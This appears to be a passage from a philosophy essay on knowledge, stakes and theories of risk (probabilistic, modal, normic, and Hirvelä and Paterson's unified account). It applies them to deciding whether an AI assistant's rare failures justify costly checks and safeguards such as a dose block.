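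Hawthorne and Stanley can reach the same result, but they need a claim about what the firm knows. They hold that whatever a person knows has an epistemic probability of 1. If the firm knew that no failure would occur, the expected harm would be zero and the firm would be right to skip the check. Since it clearly shouldn't, they would conclude that the firm doesn't know that no failure will occur.

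This is a difficulty for accounts on which a fixed high probability can be enough for knowledge. In Goodman and Salow's model, with a threshold of 99 percent, a tester can know that no failure will occur in 10,000 queries. If the firm skipped the check on those queries because of this knowledge, it would save $10,000 but add $45,000 of expected harm. So either people can know things that they shouldn't act on, as Hill and Schechter think, or the threshold has to rise when more is at stake.

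### Whether higher stakes make it harder to know

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the view that the stakes can affect whether someone knows something. A review of their book *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with two passengers who each overhear that a train is the express. Matt would find the local train slightly inconvenient. Jeremy needs the express to pay his bookie, who will otherwise cut off one of his fingers. It seems fine for Matt to board, but Jeremy should check first. If anyone who knows that the train is the express can act on it, then Matt knows this and Jeremy doesn't, although they heard the same words.

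Suppose a user and a regulator read the same report of 3 million clean tests, and both conclude that the assistant will not seriously fail on the user's 1,000 queries this year. The user plans to ask about recipes and train times, and will confirm anything medical with a pharmacist. The regulator is deciding whether hospitals may use the assistant without checking its answers, and wants to treat this user's year as typical. If higher stakes raise the standard for knowing, the user may know that no serious failure will occur in her year while the regulator doesn't. The regulator may also need more tests before she knows that the claim about the failure rate is true.

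The standard for knowledge depends on the decision a person faces, so a user about to give her child a dose that the assistant suggested might also lack knowledge. But the view has the strange consequence that if the regulator resigned, she could come to know that no failure would occur, even though she had learned nothing new about the assistant.

Hawthorne and Stanley think Fantl and McGrath's theory reverses the explanation. The theory implies that a person doesn't know something because it would be irrational to act on it, whereas Hawthorne and Stanley think it is irrational to act on it because the person doesn't know it. On Fantl and McGrath's explanation, a developer has to work out whether skipping the check is a good bet before she can tell whether she knows that no failure will occur, so her knowledge can't help her decide.

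Hawthorne and Stanley nevertheless consider letting knowledge depend on the stakes, because their own theory seems to imply that people should bet anything on what they know. They admit that this wouldn't rule out every such bet, since someone could offer terrible odds on a trivial sum. In those cases, they suggest, a person can be right to bet on what she knows and still show a dangerous habit. A developer who skips checks whenever she thinks she knows that a system won't fail will eventually skip them when she is wrong.

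*Contextualists* explain this differently. They think the standard for "know" depends on the speaker's conversation, not on what is at stake for the person whose knowledge is in question. The user could truly tell a friend, "I know it'll be fine", while the regulator truly says at a hearing, "Neither of us knows that." They don't contradict each other, just as two people don't if one calls a man tall in a conversation about jockeys and the other calls him short in one about basketball players. On the other view, the regulator would have to say, "She knows that it won't fail, but I don't, though we read the same report."

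Contextualism avoids that odd remark, but it makes "we know that this system will not fail" a poor sentence for a safety report. Engineers might write it using an ordinary standard for knowledge, and a hospital might read it using a much stricter one. Hill and Schechter avoid the problem by denying that the stakes or the conversation changes who knows. On their view, the user and the regulator have the same evidence, so either both know or neither does. They should act differently because a failure would be worse for one than for the other.

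### Knowing a probability

Sarah Moss proposes another way to connect knowledge with decisions under uncertainty. As MacFarlane describes her view in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (2019), a person's degree of confidence can itself be knowledge. On this view, someone who believes that snow is likely is just highly confident that it will snow, and needn't have any belief about objective chances, past frequencies or the strength of her evidence. Her confidence can be knowledge if it meets further conditions.

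These conditions require more than justification. Suppose 60 percent of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, and the organizers pick one attendee, Elwood, to sue. They are justified in being 60 percent confident that he climbed the fence. Moss says they don't *know* that he is 60 percent likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics.

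The clinician could be in a similar position. She may know that the assistant fails on fewer than one query in a million overall. But if she asks about a child with kidney disease and can't rule out that such questions are exceptions, she may not know that the answer she gets is very unlikely to be wrong. A deployer who cares only about the total number of failures doesn't have this problem.

MacFarlane likes the idea but thinks Moss has trouble with factivity, the principle that people can know only what is true. Suppose a fair coin has landed and a woman hasn't looked at it yet. If anyone knows a probability, she knows that the coin is 50 percent likely to have landed heads. When she looks, she will become certain of heads or certain of tails, and that will surely be knowledge too. But it can't be true both that heads is 50 percent likely and that heads is certain (or impossible), so she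 has to say now that looking at the coin will give her a false belief. MacFarlane thinks claims about probability can be true relative to one person's information and false relative to another's, which would help with this problem, but Moss rejects that idea.

The safety condition also causes trouble, because it depends on whether a belief is false in any close world. On Moss's view, "heads is 50 percent likely" doesn't describe how the world is, so it is unclear what it would mean for it to be true or false in another world. Moss answers that it is true in a world if that world is 50 percent likely to be one where the coin landed heads. But there is a close world where the coin landed tails, and that world has no chance of being one where it landed heads. Moss replies that the verdict depends on how we describe the world. If we describe it as the one where somebody flipped the coin slightly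 harder, it is still 50 percent likely to be one where the coin landed heads.

MacFarlane objects that this concedes too much. Someone could then undermine a ticket holder's claim to know that she *probably* lost just by describing a close world as the one in which she won. But she has known about that possibility since she bought the ticket, and she still seems to know that she probably lost. He suggests that Moss should stop applying the safety condition to probabilities and find another way to exclude lucky guesses.

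Neither objection undermines ordinary knowledge of the rate claim. The assistant's failure rate is a fact about the system and the queries it receives, and reading a particular answer does not change that rate. A firm can therefore use the rate to make its decision about the check without accepting Moss's theory.

### Brakes that fail in rare weather

The firm's calculation treats a risk as only a probability and a cost. The Hand formula, which US courts use to judge negligence, is based on the same idea. Under this formula, a company can skip a precaution without being negligent if the precaution would cost more than the harm multiplied by its probability. The firm fails this test if it skips the check, because it saves $100,000 but adds $450,000 of expected harm.

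Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, think the formula is inadequate for organizations so large that they are practically certain to injure someone. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail completely at one rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity. This can affect at most one ride in 10,000 in a year, and safer brakes would cost the company nearly half its profits, so we can suppose the company satisfies the formula without them. But the company also owns a car service that attracts customers partly because it is safer than the buses. The company could secretly hope for an occasional bus crash and still count as taking due care under the formula.

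They then compare two improvements that cost the same:

- *Option A:* new brakes that fail in only half of the weather conditions that now cause failures.
- *Option B:* a system that detects the dangerous weather and gives the driver time to bring the bus to a safe stop.

The warning system in Option B will sometimes fail too, so suppose that both options lead to the same number of accidents. On the *probabilistic* account, the risk of an accident is its probability, so A and B are equally good.

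On the *modal* account, which Pritchard developed, a risk is higher the less the world would have to change for the harm to happen. Option A doesn't lower this risk, because the bus could still easily meet weather that makes its brakes fail. Option B does, because the warning system would also have to fail. On Ebert, Smith and Durbach's *normic* account, which relies on Smith's idea of normality, a harm is less of a risk the more explanation it would need given the evidence. This account also favors Option B, because brake failure in weather known to cause it needs no further explanation, whereas an accident with the warning system installed would need an explanation of why the system didn't work.

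For the assistant, lowering the temperature setting is like Option A, and installing the dose block is like Option B.

Helmreich and Pritchard add that a failure is no longer remote once it happens predictably. If the dose block let through about one overdose a month, its developers couldn't keep treating each one as a surprise and would have to change the block. Helmreich and Pritchard don't claim that making failures more remote is always better than making them rarer.

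### Hirvelä and Paterson's proposal

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, argue that all three accounts are wrong. Against the probabilistic account, they use Pritchard's example of two bombs. One explodes if a certain lottery ticket wins. The other explodes only if three things all happen: a weak football team beats the best team by ten goals, the slowest horse wins a famous race by 2,000 meters, and the Queen suddenly says a sentence in Polish. Even if both bombs are equally likely to explode, the lottery bomb seems riskier.

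The modal account implies that anything that actually happens was as risky as it could be, because no world is closer than the actual one. If a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die both land on 1, on this account betting against a 1 was equally risky with either die. The normic account has a similar problem with a fair coin, because heads and tails are both perfectly normal results and so both have the maximum risk.

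On both accounts, small risks also never add up. The risk that at least one of two things will happen is only as great as the larger of the two risks. If every query in a deployment carries the same risk, the risk of a failure somewhere in a billion queries is no greater than the risk on the next query. Both accounts also rank risks without measuring how much greater one is than another, so the firm couldn't use them to decide whether the check is worth $1 per query.

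Dry spaghetti raises a further difficulty for the normic account. When someone bends a strand from both ends, it nearly always breaks into three or more pieces. This calls for an explanation, and it puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. But someone who has broken many strands knows that the next one will do the same, so it would be odd to call the risk of that happening low.

Hirvelä and Paterson propose that risk depends on how many possible worlds contain the harm and how close those worlds are to the actual one. They give each world a number for its similarity to the actual world, then divide each number by the total for all worlds. The risk of a harm is the sum of these results for the worlds where it happens. In one of their examples, five worlds have similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3.

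If the assistant gives an overdose in only one of these worlds, and that world has a similarity of 0.7 because the software draws a different seed, the risk is 0.7/3, or about 23 percent. If it gives an overdose only in the world with a similarity of 0.1, where training went quite differently, the risk is about 3 percent. Counting the worlds equally gives 20 percent in both cases. If the assistant gives an overdose in both worlds, the risk is about 27 percent, so small risks add up.

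In *Are all truths maximally risky?*, Grossi (2025) defends the modal account. He repeats Williamson's point that someone who was shot was not safe from being shot, and argues that the strange verdicts about dice come from confusing modal risk with probability. Hirvelä and Paterson's account also gives extra weight to the actual world, so if a fair die lands on 1, that result was slightly riskier than any other. Grossi would keep modal and probabilistic risk as separate notions. Hirvelä and Paterson object that people would then need a rule for choosing between them and a way to calculate with both at once.

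Developers would find the unified account hard to use. Nobody has a method for measuring how similar a world with a different seed is to the actual one, and before a release nobody knows in detail what the actual world will be like. Even if developers had this information, minimizing the risk score could lead to more injuries. Suppose Option A leads to one bus accident every four years and Option B to one every three. If the worlds where Option B causes accidents are different enough from the actual one, Option B still has the lower risk score, so a company that minimized its score would choose it.

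When two safeguards are equally reliable, developers have a good practical reason to prefer the one whose failures would need explaining. If an overdose gets past the dose block, engineers can look for the fault and fix it, whereas a failure due to bad luck may leave them with nothing to fix. But if the preferred safeguard lets through more overdoses than the other, developers need the failure rates to judge whether that advantage is worth the extra injuries.
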